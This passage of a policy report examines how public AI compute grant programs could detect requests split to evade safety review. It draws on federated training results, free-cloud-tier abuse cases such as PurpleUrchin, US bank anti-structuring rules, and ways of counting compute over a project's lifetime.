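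US national laboratories have also trained models across public supercomputers. Kotevska and colleagues report tests in which three nuclear weapons laboratories continued training Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. In a separate project, four supercomputers jointly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry data, using more than 1,700 GPUs from three manufacturers. The combined model did better than any single site's version.

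That chemistry project had reserved 64 nodes at every site for the same period. In a smaller test without reservations, queue times varied unpredictably and could take up most of the total time. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026) also identifies scheduling as a major unsolved problem. Someone with fifteen ordinary grants would probably face these delays, since a joint reservation requires the computing centers to cooperate.

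#### What the losses mean for a threshold

If the pieces spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 743,000 H100-hours, which still fits into fifteen grants of 50,000 hours. At 63 percent, it would need about 1.1 million hours, or 23 grants. Inefficiency would therefore give a program some protection, but not much. Neither figure accounts for a weaker final model, and nobody has shown that the losses would stay this small for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP split across separately granted allocations.

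Communication limits don't prevent splitting when the work divides naturally into independent parts. Fifteen projects can each run an existing model, generate training data or test different settings, and combine their files at the end. Grants on the same supercomputer are easier to combine than grants at distant sites because the jobs share a fast network, but a single operator can see all of those jobs.

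### Honest reasons for several grants

Many published AI projects openly combine grants. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes a European language model, credits three EuroHPC grants. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a collection of training text in 36 languages, lists EuroHPC grants on three machines as well as Norway's national computing resources. Companies do this too. *TabPFN-3* (Hollmann, Hutter and colleagues, 2026), on a model built by the startup Prior Labs, acknowledges EuroHPC allocations on LUMI and on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona.

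Some programs encourage researchers to seek more than one grant. ACCESS suggests that researchers who will eventually need a Maximize project start with a smaller one while they wait for the next review round. INCITE advises applicants to get a small award first so they can measure how their code performs. ACCESS also permits separate projects for teaching and for science gateways, and its review panel sometimes tells an investigator to divide the work.

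In other cases, Kotevska and colleagues point out, privacy law, export controls or secrecy may prevent institutions from pooling their data, so each has to train on its own machine. Palanciyan and colleagues argue that individual public allocations are too small for training language models, so academic groups have to combine them. Apertus had a large enough allocation, but few groups will ever get one that size.

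A program that banned parallel grants would therefore hurt many of the researchers it exists to support. It could instead let them hold several grants and review their combined size.

### Telling one project from many

Surface similarities between requests are a poor guide to whether they were split from one larger need. Five students might share an advisor, a body of code and a downloaded model. Their five requests for 1,000 hours would look related on almost every measure, even though each is for a different thesis.

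Staff could ask what would happen if the program approved only one of the requests. A student could still finish a thesis with one approved request, but the company would have a badly undertrained model after only a fifteenth of its training run. Requests probably belong together if they contribute to the same model, continue from the same saved files, or make sense only as parts of a common plan. INCITE's reviewers already ask a similar question about how the work of a proposal's investigators fits together, though they see a connection as a strength.

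Network traffic can also provide some evidence. Sites that train one model together must exchange updates regularly, and even the tiny model on three supercomputers required 1.3 gibibytes per message. But scientists move large files for many reasons, and Lidin and colleagues compressed their updates more than 146-fold. Unusual traffic is therefore enough reason to call the principal investigator, but not to refuse a request.

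Disclosure is more useful. ACCESS already expects Maximize applicants to describe their other computing, and a program could ask everyone, whatever the size of their request, which other grants or rented computers they will use for the same model. The student could answer in one line. A company that left out fourteen other grants would have given a false answer, which is much easier to penalize than an ambiguous relationship between projects. Published acknowledgments would later provide a partial check, but by then the model would already exist.

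None of the program rules or studies described here documents a case of someone deliberately splitting a request for public AI computing. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because ACCESS keeps requests confidential and successful splitting would look like a set of ordinary grants in its public list of awards. Applicants also have no safety review to avoid at present, only longer forms, stricter merit review and longer waits. ACCESS does seem to expect some pressure on its limits. It warns that, because small requests are easy to submit, it "will hold firm to the resource limits" for each type of project.

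## What does abuse of free cloud computing show?

Nobody has documented a split request for public AI computing, but companies that give computing away have spent years dealing with people who open many accounts to collect more of it. Their experience shows what can happen when small amounts of computing are very easy to get, though the comparison with public programs is loose because most of these companies let customers sign up in minutes without talking to anyone.

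### What companies give away

A free tier lets anyone run small programs on a company's machines at no charge. Heroku, a Salesforce service that hosts web applications, had one until 2022. Cloud companies also give credits to start-ups, hoping they will become paying customers as they grow.

Programmers often get free continuous integration too, which means the provider's machines automatically build and test a program whenever they change its code. GitHub, which stores code for millions of programmers, gave each free account 2,000 minutes of this a month, or about 33 hours, according to *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022).

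AI companies now offer free trials and credits for using their models. Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*, an interview with the payments company Stripe, describes free computing as the new cost of winning customers, replacing much of what companies once spent on advertising. Singh (2026) points out in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* that ordinary software costs almost nothing to provide to one more customer, whereas an AI company pays for every answer.

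### Why small allowances are worth collecting

Morin estimates that each free account in one large scheme cost GitHub $15 a month, and that accounts at other services cost $7 to $10. Most abusers in the older cases mined cryptocurrency by running calculations that earn digital coins. Thousands of accounts can mine separately, without the communication losses that make it harder to train one model across several grants.

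Morin estimates that the scheme would use about $103,000 of GitHub's resources to earn $137. Those resources equal almost 7,000 monthly account allowances of $15, each of which would earn the miner about two cents. Mining this way makes sense only if someone else pays for the computing and software opens the accounts.

Rising cryptocurrency prices made abusing free cloud computing more attractive. LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* notes that the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, and argues that attacking free tiers became profitable enough to be a full-time job. Several providers restricted their free offers during those months or soon afterward, which is consistent with this explanation.

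### The PurpleUrchin campaign

Sysdig, a cloud security company, uncovered the best-documented campaign after noticing suspicious behavior in a software package on Docker Hub, a public software library. Its researchers traced the package to an operation with more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 accounts at Buddy, another testing service. They named the operation PurpleUrchin and published their findings in October 2022.

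Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a far larger operation in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in January 2023. The team used more than 250 gigabytes of data connected with the campaign to count over 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, and trace the activity back to August 2019. The operation continued after Sysdig published its report and peaked in November 2022, when it was creating three to five GitHub accounts every minute.

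Unit 42 counted more than 40 times as many accounts as Sysdig. The teams had different data, and Unit 42's total covers several years, so Sysdig didn't necessarily miss most of the accounts active in October 2022. Still, the operation had run for about three years before Sysdig described it. Some accounts left unpaid bills, but one of the largest Unit 42 found was $190. A provider would have had little reason to investigate a debt of that size unless it knew about the others.

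### A fraud that got past human approval

Public evidence about abuse of start-up credits is thinner. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, a 2025 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Brooklyn, describes the nearest case. Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks, a cryptocurrency promoter from Nebraska, defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million of computing. At the H100 price used earlier, $3.5 million would rent about 1.9 million GPU-hours, more than the largest British grant.

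Parks registered numerous accounts under various names and company affiliations, some with email addresses from companies he really operated. He told one provider that he was building an online training business to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the business nor the students existed. The providers approved higher levels of service, and Parks deflected their questions about odd usage and unpaid bills. In August 2025, four years after the scheme ended, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

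Parks mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing. By Morin's estimate, PurpleUrchin earned about a tenth of a cent per dollar. Different coins and machines probably explain part of the gap, but Parks also had more to gain from each account because he persuaded providers to raise his limits. Public programs could be misled in the same way, since they also rely on people to judge an applicant's story.

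### AI credits as the new target

By 2026, abusers were also collecting AI credits. In *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc*, Roberts (2026) reports that thieves sign up for trials at many companies and resell the tokens or use them for their own projects. Their software can use up a trial in minutes, before an investigator can look at the account.

Stripe's estimates of multi-account abuse vary. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to it, while the interview in Every puts such abusers at about 7 percent of sign-ups. Stripe has an interest in drawing attention to the problem because it sells a tool against it, but it also sees payments at many companies. Abuse at either rate would be very costly for a business that pays for each trial.

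Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Part of that increase could reflect better detection. They also found ten times as much attempted abuse at AI start-ups that let customers sign themselves up and connect their own software directly as at AI companies that sell to large businesses.

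Small companies describe the same problem. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) reports losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year at ChatPRD, an AI service for product managers. People collected its free trials or resold its promotional codes, and Vo unknowingly paid for someone to make maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite.

There is also a market for access obtained this way. *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026) describes fraudsters who sell access to leading AI models at a tenth of the normal price. As noted earlier, Britain's cyber agency has warned that hackers buy from illegal resellers, though it didn't say how those resellers obtained their access. If some of it came from free trials, many tiny entitlements have already helped people do harm without anyone combining them to train a model.

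### What the companies did about it

#### Lower limits

Travis CI, a testing service popular with volunteer programmers, cut its free offer in November 2020. According to Travis CI's *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), abusers had been tying up its queues and slowing the service for everyone. The company now gave people who worked only on public code a single allotment of 10,000 credits, enough for about 1,000 minutes. Someone on the mailing list of EPICS, control software for scientific instruments, wrote that one build of that software could take 190 minutes, so the allotment would cover five builds.

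Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, could apply for more. But the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that the project no longer qualified after seven and a half years on the service. *Bye bye Travis CI* (2021) explains that the new rules excluded projects with commercial sponsors or paid staff, and companies paid for the developer's work on curl. The rules probably excluded few miners, because they could leave sponsors off the application.

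Travis CI later said it was confident that it had brought abuse of its open-source offer under control. In October 2021, however, it reported that miners were still using its free-trial credits, and it began asking new trial users for a payment card.

#### Payment cards

A few months earlier, in May 2021, GitHub's competitor GitLab (2021) began requiring new free users to verify a payment card before they could run tests on its machines. It didn't charge the card, and it exempted paying customers and members of its education and open-source programs. GitLab called the measure imperfect but expected each new barrier to make abuse more expensive.

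The card requirement helped for a while, but abuse was rising again by September, according to GitLab's *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, an internal proposal. Some miners were using one card to validate many accounts, and GitLab's staff couldn't tell which accounts shared a card. The proposal was to store each card's last four digits, its type and the time of the check, a change that would take one engineer about a month. About 100 of every million users would share any given four digits by chance, so a match wouldn't prove much on its own, but it would let staff examine accounts as a group.

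In November, GitLab announced that it would also limit free testing for most public projects, again exempting members of its open-source program. Years later, GitLab still acknowledged in *Instance Resiliency* that its defenses affected free and trial users' experience.

#### Ending the free offer

Other companies withdrew free services. In June 2021, Docker gave free users 11 days' notice that it would stop automatically building their software, a service it had offered for seven years (Docker, 2021). Vo permanently ended ChatPRD's free trials.

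In August 2022, Heroku announced the end of its free plans, saying that its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. The company didn't name PurpleUrchin. The change also affected many legitimate users. More than 20,000 people with diabetes or parents of children with diabetes used Heroku to run Nightscout, software for monitoring blood sugar remotely. Most of their applications were on free plans. Heroku's new low-cost plan for running applications cost $5 a month.

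Heroku then restored some free access in a form closer to a public computing program. By the end of 2022, it was giving more than 17,000 students credits of $13 a month for a year through a GitHub student program. It also invited open-source projects to apply for credits, and its staff reviewed applications every month.

#### Screening at sign-up

AI companies increasingly try to identify abusers before giving them any free tokens. Stripe's tool scores new accounts using signals such as the internet address, email domain and device, and compares them with past abuse at other companies. Lin and Wang report that the tool blocked 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months and prevented an estimated $4.4 million in losses, or $8 per blocked trial.

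According to Roberts, one start-up told Stripe that blocking fraudulent accounts raised the share of its sign-ups who became customers from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If it kept all its real customers, 88 of every 100 earlier sign-ups were fraudulent. These results all come from Stripe or its clients. Stripe advertises on its product page, *Abuse prevention*, that the tool doesn't turn away legitimate customers, but the figures don't show how many honest people it blocked.

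### How close is the comparison?

Automated account creation would be much harder at a public program. In about seven to eleven hours at its peak rate, PurpleUrchin could have created as many accounts as ACCESS has active projects. No university would issue email addresses that fast, and program staff would notice so many applications.

But someone splitting a large AI project doesn't need thousands of identities. Fifteen grants of 50,000 hours would be enough for the 10²⁴ FLOP run described earlier, and each would be valuable enough to justify writing an application by hand. The table values the grants at $1.80 per H100-hour.

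| Offer | Approximate value | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI free trial, from Stripe's loss estimate | $8 | Automatic |
| Free GitHub account | $15 a month | Automatic |
| ACCESS Explore, upper limit | $5,400 | Staff, usually within two weeks |
| EuroHPC Playground | $9,000 | Staff, two working days |
| UK Gateway | $18,000 | Staff, about one month until access |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, upper limit | $90,000 | Staff, four working days |

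Fast Lane most resembles free cloud computing, since it offers a lot of computing after a short check and doesn't require a university post. Its applicants are companies, and the Parks case suggests that a matching company email address is weak evidence of a real project. A person who reads an application is a better safeguard than an automatic form, but mainly if they check the applicant's story with someone else, such as a student's advisor or a company's customers.

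Public programs do have more time to catch a problem. A full Gateway grant would keep 64 GPUs busy for six and a half days, whereas a token thief can finish in minutes. Programs could use that time to check how a new project uses its first hours.

The screening tools that AI companies use would work poorly in public computing programs. Students at one university share an email domain and often a network, so a system that treats shared domains and networks as warning signs would flag whole departments. Many researchers also have good reasons to hold several grants, so holding several is weaker evidence of abuse than signing up for twenty free trials of the same service.

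Public programs can therefore draw only a fairly narrow lesson from the cloud companies, which is that a light tier encourages duplicate requests when approval is automatic, new identities are easy to get and nobody can see which accounts belong together. Institutional email addresses make identities harder to get, but they don't link one request to another. GitLab's card check failed for the same reason, even though a card is harder to get than an email address. A program could still approve a first small grant within a day, and have someone look at both projects before approving a second for the same laboratory or company.

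## What do bank reporting rules teach about split requests?

US banks also have to work out which small transactions belong together, and they have had written rules for this since 1987. They must report large amounts of cash to the government, and must add related transactions together before deciding whether the total is large enough to report. Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is itself a crime, called structuring.

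### From a cash deposit to a crime

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and investigators can search for it later. It identifies the person at the counter and anyone that person is acting for, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The bank must file even if it suspects nothing, and the customer can still complete the transaction.

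The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to combine cash transactions at all its US branches for reporting if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Visiting two branches therefore doesn't avoid the report. Weekend deposits count toward the next business day.

For smaller amounts, banks have to use their judgment. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, explains that a bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect someone designed them to evade a reporting rule. An amount close to $10,000 does not by itself require a report.

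Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a customer commits the offense of structuring only if they act for the purpose of evading a report. FinCEN's definition of structuring includes transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

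Suppose a restaurant owner makes two cash deposits of $6,000.

| Timing and place | Owner's purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both on Monday, at two branches of one bank | Any | Currency transaction report for $12,000, if the bank knows both are for the owner |
| Saturday and Monday, at one bank | Any | The same report, because Saturday's deposit counts as Monday's |
| Monday and Tuesday, at one bank | Depositing each day's takings | No report |
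| Monday and Tuesday, at one bank | Avoiding a report | Structuring, and a suspicious activity report if the bank suspects it |
| Both on Monday, at two different banks | Avoiding a report | Structuring, and a suspicious activity report if either bank suspects it |

Deposits on Monday and Tuesday look the same to the bank whether or not the owner split the cash to avoid a report. Splitting it within a single day for that purpose is the same offense, even if the bank adds up the deposits and files the report anyway.

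The national threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on increases that could depend on how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A Senate bill, the U.S. Congress's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), would require higher thresholds. A House proposal, the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years.

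FinCEN has set much lower thresholds for some businesses near the Mexican border, such as firms that cash checks or transfer money. From March 2025, these businesses had to report cash transactions above $200, and that September FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K*, 2025). A year later, certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico still had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026).

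### Lawful money and the question of intent

In January 1994, the Supreme Court made structuring harder to prosecute by ruling in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that the government had to prove customers knew it was illegal. Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring law, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, a 2017 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

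The government now has to show that the customer split the transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid a report. It doesn't have to show that the customer knew splitting was a crime or that the money came from a crime.

This exposed people with lawful earnings to serious losses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes and investigates structuring, could get a warrant to seize an account by showing probable cause that the owner had structured deposits. The inspector general's auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized property through a civil process, mainly for structuring. They could determine the source of the money in 278 of the sampled investigations. In 252 of those (91 percent), they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used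 it for another illegal activity.

The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. The sample left out criminal forfeitures and cases that the IRS pursued mainly for another crime, so the 91 percent figure doesn't mean that most structuring is harmless. But it is good evidence of what can happen when investigators act on a pattern of deposits alone.

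IRS agents usually interviewed owners after seizing their money, often on the same day and before the owners knew about the seizure. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, but TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered those explanations in 43 of them. Law enforcement also had a financial reason to pursue these cases. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases from 2012 to 2015, 44 percent went to other agencies, mostly state and local ones that had taken part.

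The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop pursuing lawful money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. In 2017, members of Congress reintroduced a bill to write such a limit into law, according to Money Laundering News (2017), and Congress adopted one in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The act allows the IRS to seize structured funds only if they came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to hide another crime, though structuring lawful money is still an offense.

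FinCEN continued this retreat in its 2025 guidance, reminding banks that amounts near $10,000 aren't suspicious in themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury under secretary said it was inefficient and unnecessary for banks to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for structuring.

### Twenty million reports a year

Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. The 2023 reports took about 2.8 million hours to file, based on FinCEN's estimate of eight minutes each. Many banks told GAO that the estimate was too low because it left out managers' reviews.

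Investigators open few of these reports. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. This percentage is imprecise because users can read some details without opening a report and can download thousands of reports that they never read.

In GAO's survey of the 327 agencies with direct access, an estimated 91 percent considered currency transaction reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But an estimated 90 percent could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently. Between 2020 and 2022, IRS investigators traced an average of only 35 new cases a year to currency transaction reports, or roughly one for every half-million reports filed. Other agencies rarely track such outcomes, though, and investigators mostly use the reports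 in cases they have already opened.

Much of the volume of filings comes from the $10,000 threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and never adjusted for inflation. With that adjustment, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and filings would have been at least 90 percent lower in every year since 2014. Doubling it to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65 percent. However, most of the agencies surveyed opposed an increase, and about half thought a lower threshold would help them.

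Counting only the reports that investigators open also leaves out how the rules affect people who try to avoid being reported. Officials told GAO that the rules push criminals into behavior that is easier to notice, such as structuring. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The inspector general's findings are a reason not to count every instance as a criminal caught.

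### Translating the rules to computing

| Element | Bank rule | Possible rule for a grant program |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars in cash | Training FLOP, converted to hours on each chip |
| Time window | One business day | 12 months or longer |
| Person behind the request | The customer at the counter and anyone the customer acts for | The principal investigator and whoever will control the model |
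| Suspicion | Report to FinCEN, from $5,000 | Report to the program's safety staff, at any size |
| Splitting | A crime if the purpose was to avoid a report | A breach of terms if the purpose was to avoid safety review |

Suppose a program's safety panel reviews projects of 70,000 H100-hours or more, and a company submits two requests for 40,000 hours each. The panel will review the requests only if the program adds them together, for a total of 80,000 hours.

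#### Units

A bank can add two $6,000 cash deposits directly, but a computing program has to convert GPU-hours on different chips to FLOP before adding them.

By 2023, $10,000 bought only what about $1,370 had bought in 1972, so the bank rule had come to cover many more ordinary transactions. A threshold fixed in GPU-hours would have the opposite problem because, as calculated earlier, it would miss more and more of the projects a program wanted to review over time.

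#### Time windows

A one-day window would be nearly useless for computing, because the company could send its second request the next day. With a 12-month window, it would have to wait a year. Someone who stayed just below 70,000 hours in every 12-month period would need about ten years to collect 700,000, as long as the program could tell that the requests belonged to the same project.

#### The person behind a request

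A principal investigator, like a customer at a bank counter, may be acting for someone else. If fifteen engineers each apply for hours to train their employer's model, a limit on hours per investigator would apply to each engineer separately. Their requests would count as one user's if the program added up hours by who will control the model.

FinCEN has had to decide when companies with the same owner count as one customer. One ruling concerned an owner with three companies, one of which paid the employees of all three from its account. FinCEN said that whether to combine transactions depends on all the facts and circumstances, not on common ownership alone. It later issued further guidance because the ruling covered only that owner's situation.

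A computing program could similarly check whether two applicants share money, staff or a model. It shouldn't combine the requests of everyone at one university, since almost any large university would exceed 70,000 hours and the total would reveal little. Bank reports that name dozens of people present a similar problem. Some officials told GAO that reports with more than 50 parties were hard to interpret and produced false matches, although investigators accessed 52 percent of them in 2023, compared with 2.3 percent of all reports.

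Banks must combine only the transactions they know are related, and they differ in how hard they look for connections. One large bank collected the names of people making cash transactions of $500 or more, while three others did so only above $10,000. A computing program can avoid this problem by asking applicants about their other computing, as suggested earlier.

#### Suspicion

Program staff could be required to tell a safety officer when they suspect applicants have split a project. As with deposits, a single request just below the threshold shouldn't be enough to raise suspicion, but two such requests that continue training from the same saved model would be good grounds for it.

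### Where the comparison fails

Banks have to infer a customer's purpose from the amounts and dates of cash transactions, but computing applicants have to describe their projects. If two requests describe the same model, staff can see the connection before either project starts. This should make it easier to avoid the IRS's mistake of acting on a pattern before asking for an explanation.

Computing programs also handle far fewer cases than banks do. Banks and other businesses file more than 80,000 currency transaction reports per working day, whereas just over 2,000 ACCESS projects run jobs in a typical month. A bank needs rules that software can apply to millions of transactions, but program staff can read every request and call the applicant when something is unclear. They therefore have less need for a routine report on everyone whose request exceeds a fixed size.

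Honest researchers probably have more reasons to split their work than most bank customers have to split their deposits. A restaurant owner may make several deposits because the cash comes in each day, but few people need to divide a single pile of cash. Computing programs sometimes encourage researchers to hold several grants. If a program treated multiple grants as evidence of evasion, it would probably wrongly accuse even more people than the IRS did.

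A false alarm is also more disruptive in computing than in banking. A currency transaction report takes the bank minutes and doesn't hold up the deposit, while a safety review might delay a project by two weeks, so a program should combine requests only when it has evidence that they serve one project. But a safety review can stop a dangerous project before it starts, whereas a currency transaction report is filed after the deposit.

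### What a program could adopt without new law

A program could adopt most of these rules in its application terms. The terms could require applicants to list all other computing they have requested or received for the same model in the past 12 months, and could forbid dividing a request to avoid safety review. The program would then compare the total with its threshold. ACCESS already restricts how investigators divide their research among requests, so such a rule would not be a big departure.

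The application form should state the threshold next to the signature. Homeland Security officials told GAO that a higher cash threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what the threshold was. A computing program that recalculates its threshold every year could have the same problem, but applicants who have signed a form showing the current threshold can't easily claim they didn't know it.

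The requirement to list other computing would probably be easier to enforce than the ban on splitting, because the program wouldn't have to prove why someone made several requests. A student who forgot to list a 500-hour grant could correct the form.

If an applicant leaves out something larger, staff should ask for an explanation before imposing a penalty. They could pause a large project while they wait. If the explanation is good, the program can add the requests together and continue the review. If the applicant deliberately misled the program, the program could cancel the unused hours and refuse new requests for several years.

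Someone outside the team that allocates computing should make the final decision. Canceled hours go back to the program, which may have a long queue, so its staff have a weaker form of the incentive that police had when they received a share of forfeited money.

A program can require its own staff to report suspected splitting and add the same duty to its contracts with computing centers. Principal investigators and project members could accept this duty in the terms of use. But a student who notices that an advisor's five projects are all training one model may be afraid to report it, so the program should offer a confidential contact.

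Terms of use don't bind people who never accepted them, such as a funder who pays several researchers to apply. The terms also can't make a private cloud company reveal what an applicant has rented. Only legislation could impose prison sentences or require every provider to report, and the record on structuring is a reason to be cautious about criminal penalties.

The heaviest penalty a program can impose is exclusion, which matters little to someone who already has the finished model. The program should therefore add up related requests before it releases the computing hours, while it can still refuse them.

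## How should computing be counted over the life of a project?

Projects often keep growing after a program approves them. A team can ask for more hours during an award (a supplement), more time to use them (an extension), another award when the current one ends (a renewal), a larger tier (an upgrade) or a different machine (a transfer). Each request may be small, even if the project eventually uses several times the 70,000 H100-hours at which a new applicant would go to the safety panel.

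### How an award grows at ACCESS

For Explore, Discover and Accelerate projects, ACCESS releases the second half of the credits through a supplement request, and the release depends on a progress report. Its policies also describe a one-time supplement of up to half the tier's limit. The two are probably the same, because the limit applies for the whole life of the project and a separate supplement could bring a project to 150 percent of it.

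A project that runs out of credits can apply for a larger tier. It then starts with half of the new tier's limit, minus the credits it has already used. The table shows this for a project that has one funding grant and uses all its credits before each upgrade, with credits converted at the DeltaAI rate of about 133 credits per H100-hour.

| Step | Credits added | Total credits | Total H100-hours |
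|---|---|---|---|
| Explore award | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,500 |
| Progress report | 200,000 | 400,000 | 3,000 |
| Upgrade to Discover | 350,000 | 750,000 | 5,600 |
| Progress report | 750,000 | 1,500,000 | 11,250 |
| Upgrade to Accelerate | 0 | 1,500,000 | 11,250 |
| Progress report | 1,500,000 | 3,000,000 | 22,500 |
| Renewal under a new funding grant, both halves | 3,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 45,000 |

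The upgrade to Accelerate adds no credits at first because half of the Accelerate limit equals the whole Discover limit. The wait for more credits may be short, since ACCESS lets applicants attach their progress report to the upgrade request. If ACCESS didn't subtract earlier use, a project could collect 4.9 million credits instead of 3 million by moving through the three tiers.

The lifetime cap on each funding grant is also 3 million credits. A project without a grant can be extended 12 months at a time, up to five years in total, but its limit stays the same. ACCESS therefore already tracks lifetime totals for small and medium projects and caps them at about a third of the 70,000-hour trigger.

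That total restarts when a project renews under a new funding grant. The project loses its unused credits and is entitled to the full limit again, even if it is still training the same model. The team also chooses its tier again at renewal, according to ACCESS's *How-To*. If each grant lasted three years, a team would take more than nine years to pass 70,000 hours this way, so repeated renewal is a slow way to avoid the trigger.

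Maximize projects can grow much faster. They renew every year, and ACCESS sets no limit on their supplements, although the computing centers may. Our company could receive 1,000,000 GPU-hours and ask for another 500,000 six months later. When machines are busy, ACCESS may hold such a request for the next committee meeting, but at other times the full committee might not see it.

### How other programs handle growth

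INCITE reviews multiyear projects every year. Under INCITE's *Renewal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, the project leader reports how much of the award the team has used, how many people used it and how large the jobs were. The leader also lists the node-hours for each milestone and explains any change in goals, methods or staff. Experts check the project's progress before INCITE decides how much time the project gets the next year. INCITE does not extend projects past their approved term, so a team that wants more time has to submit a new proposal.

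A safety reviewer could learn a lot from these reports, but would need to add up each project's computing across years. Suppose a project gets 2 million node-hours on Frontier each year for three years and spends them all on one model. At 40 percent utilization, it would perform 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ in total. It would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ in April of the third year, although it would perform less than half that amount in any single year.

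The three-year total would still be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the 32 percent utilization that researchers measured on Frontier for a trillion-parameter model. At 40 percent utilization, if trials and failures used a quarter of the hours, the final model's training would total just under 10²⁵ FLOP. Most INCITE projects don't train language models, so few would come near this figure. But a program needs a second, lifetime threshold to detect when a model approaches 10²⁵ FLOP, since this project would pass the ordinary 70,000-hour trigger in about eight days.

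NAIRR project leaders send short updates after one month and six months and a three-page report at the end, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's guide *Allocations* says NAIRR may approve an extension depending on the project's scope and whether the machine has capacity. A total used for safety purposes should also include the hours from any start-up project that came before the full request.

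In Britain, the one-off Gateway top-up can take a project from 10,000 to 15,000 GPU-hours. Under the tiers proposed earlier, this would move it from the small tier to the medium one, so staff should verify the team's identity and ask for a release plan before granting the top-up. In Europe, a company that won four consecutive Fast Lane grants of 50,000 hours could receive 200,000 hours in a year without requesting more than 70,000 at once.

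### One project under three rules

The next table shows an invented project that trains one model on H100s for three years. In this example, the program has a 70,000-hour trigger and the team uses all its hours. The last column shows which rule requires a safety review for the first time.

| Month | Request | Hours added | Past 12 months | Since the start | First review under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
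| 1 | First award | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | |
| 7 | Supplement | 15,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | |
| 13 | Renewal | 30,000 | 45,000 | 75,000 | Lifetime total |
| 19 | Supplement | 15,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 | |
| 22 | Upgrade | 30,000 | 75,000 | 120,000 | Yearly total |
| 25 | Renewal | 60,000 | 105,000 | 180,000 | |
| 31 | Supplement | 80,000 | 170,000 | 260,000 | Per-request rule |

Under the per-request rule, the project receives 180,000 hours, or about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, before anyone reviews its safety. If the team had split its last request into two requests of 40,000 hours each, that rule would never have required a review. A rule based on the yearly total requires a review after 90,000 hours, and one based on the lifetime total requires it after 45,000.

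The yearly column uses a rolling window, which always covers the most recent 12 months. A total that resets on a fixed date is easier to calculate but also easier to get around. Caltech's *Rates* describes a campus computing service that uses this kind of total, with prices that depend on how much a customer has spent since the start of the fiscal year. If a grant program reset its safety total the same way, a team could get 60,000 hours in the last month of one year and 60,000 in the first month of the next without a review.

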